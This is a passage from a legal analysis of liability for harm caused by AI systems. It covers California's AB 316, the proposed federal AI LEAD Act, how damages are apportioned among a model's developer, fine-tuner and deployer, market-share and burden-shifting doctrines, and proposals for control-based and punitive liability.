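Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer because the chatbot was a separate legal entity, as Lior recounts. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a similar defense. Defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers developers, fine-tuners and deployers.

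The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that another company was more to blame, and these are the fine-tuner's best arguments. The bill's author calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), but it gives an injured person no new claim.

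### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. Its definition of a system's design includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care.

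The bill would also protect a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer that hosts fine-tuning has authorised the change, so it could not use this exemption, although it could still argue that its model was sound when supplied.

The bill has made little progress. According to PolicyRisk, Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026, but the latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* is the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

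Other proposals followed in the autumn of 2026. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position sets him against much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). A House bill by Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, which could put California's new law at risk (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

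The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state bill on product liability for frontier AI. Under its definition, a court would judge a model's capabilities as they stand after fine-tuning, so a developer could not rely on the original model's limited capabilities.

### Dividing the damages

Suppose the student's losses come to $1,000,000. The developer hosted the training and gave no warning, so a jury assigns it 50% of the responsibility, with 30% to the fine-tuner and 20% to the deployer. The fine-tuner is bankrupt and uninsured.

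If each company owes only its own share, the student receives $700,000. Under joint liability, each company owes the student the whole amount, and the companies divide it among themselves. The two solvent companies bear 70% of the responsibility. If the law splits the missing $300,000 between them in proportion to their shares, the developer pays 50/70 of the total and the deployer 20/70.

| | Own share only | Joint liability, missing share spread |
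|---|---|---|
| Developer (50%) | $500,000 | $714,286 |
| Fine-tuner (30%, bankrupt) | $0 | $0 |
| Deployer (20%) | $200,000 | $285,714 |
| Student receives | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

Without the spreading rule, the loss stays with whichever company the student collects from. If that were the deployer, it would pay $1,000,000, recover $500,000 from the developer and bear the other $500,000 itself.

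American states use different systems, and some combine them. In an ordinary negligence claim in California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the student's losses were economic, the student would receive all of that and 70% of the remaining $400,000, or $880,000 in total.

The case for joint liability is that someone has to bear the missing share, and it is fairer for two careless companies to bear it than for a student who did nothing wrong. But a company with a small share of the blame can end up paying for everyone. Developers would probably respond by requiring fine-tuners to carry insurance, which would help injured people but could shut out some small firms.

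Under the EU directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and no contract between them can reduce the student's claim. Whoever pays can seek reimbursement from the others under national law. A manufacturer can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company whose component it uses. If no liable company can pay, a member state may use a compensation fund but need not create one.

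The AI LEAD Act is less clear. Companies that contributed to the harm would be jointly liable, but only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which sounds as if each would pay only for its own share. A separate rule would let the student recover from a deployer if the developer is insolvent. A company that produces an AI system counts as a developer, and this might include the fine-tuner. The deployer might then have to pay the bankrupt fine-tuner's share, even though the deployer was the least to blame in this example.

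### When the cause cannot be traced

These calculations assume that all three companies contributed to the injury. Sometimes only one of several careless defendants caused it, and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet struck his eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it.

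The school assistant case is different, because the companies' contributions combined to cause the harm. *Summers* would help if two fine-tuners had trained the model in turn, one on flawed code and the other on bad medical advice, and either could have caused the dangerous answer alone. Shifting the burden of proof makes sense here because the companies, unlike the student, may still have copies of the model from each stage and can test them.

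*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with a larger group of possible culprits. Many companies had sold DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, and some daughters of women who took it developed cancer years later. The daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The same court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

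Lior thinks this rule suits AI because a few large companies that use similar methods dominate the industry, and some harms will take years to appear. It would also encourage companies to keep track of their products. She acknowledges that courts have rarely applied the rule outside DES cases, partly because they require products that are practically identical.

AI models differ too much for market share to be a good measure of responsibility. Suppose a school service sent its questions to models from several developers and kept no record of which had answered. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, flawed code affected some models much more reliably than others, so dividing the damages by market share would charge some developers for a fault their models rarely or never show. Testing each model would be fairer, as long as the companies still had the versions the service used.

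A hosted service usually keeps records that could identify the model, but published weights leave none. Ramakrishnan observes that this gives a developer a perverse reason to prefer the riskier form of release. In his view, strict liability makes this worse, because under negligence a developer could at least be at fault for choosing the riskier form without good reason.

### Liability that follows control

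Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, proposes dividing responsibility according to control. Existing rules mostly treat a fine-tuner as a user of someone else's model. Zhang argues that fine-tuning changes what a model can do and which risks it carries, so the fine-tuner should answer for the changes it controls. The fine-tuner would owe a duty of care throughout the fine-tuned model's life and be separately liable for its data. It would also have to disclose risks and keep records. A court would apply an objective standard to decide which new capabilities the fine-tuner should have foreseen, whatever its engineers actually expected.

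The separate liability for data fits the school assistant well because the harm began when the fine-tuner chose flawed code as training data. The objective standard also covers the engineers who expected nothing worse than bad programs.

Control is easier to divide in some supply chains than in others. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* notes that open weights spread control among several organisations. With hosted fine-tuning, the developer and the fine-tuner share control, so both would be responsible, and a court would still have to decide each one's share of the liability. Lior reaches a similar result by treating an AI system as an agent with several principals, who would be jointly liable if they shared control.

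The weakness of basing liability on control alone is that a company can control something without understanding it, as a fine-tuner does when its data carry hidden traits from another model. Zhang's objective standard might excuse that fine-tuner, but a control rule would not.

### What compensation cannot do

If every company took reasonable care and the assistant still gave a dangerous dose, the student's negligence claim fails. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer is liable for a defect that science could have discovered, even if no sensible company would have paid to look for it. The student has no claim under the directive only if nobody could have discovered the defect and the country has kept the defence for such cases.

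Compensation also does little to condemn a company. The student's $1,000,000 is the same whether the developer overlooked the danger or hid it, and an insurer may pay it. Many cases settle before any finding of fault, as Megan Garcia's did. Petrin's view that true gaps in liability are rare is therefore more convincing for compensation than for blame.

Legal blame mainly takes the form of penalties, and many penalties depend on what a company knew. Punitive damages, for example, generally require at least reckless indifference to other people's safety. Prosecutors, and claimants seeking punitive damages, therefore face the questions about scattered knowledge that the student could avoid.

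Like pooling knowledge, these penalties can discourage research. Ramakrishnan explains that strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence of risk would still help claimants prove causation and juries might still award higher damages against a company that knew of the risk.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent evaluators. For catastrophes, he would consider making directors personally liable. These measures would make ignorance more expensive, and they would work best against a developer rich enough to pay. They would have little effect on the bankrupt fine-tuner, or on a developer whose model had caused more damage than it could pay for. Ramakrishnan fears that such a developer might take greater risks in the hope of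 earning its way out. He concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate dangers before anyone is hurt, with independent inspectors to check that they do.
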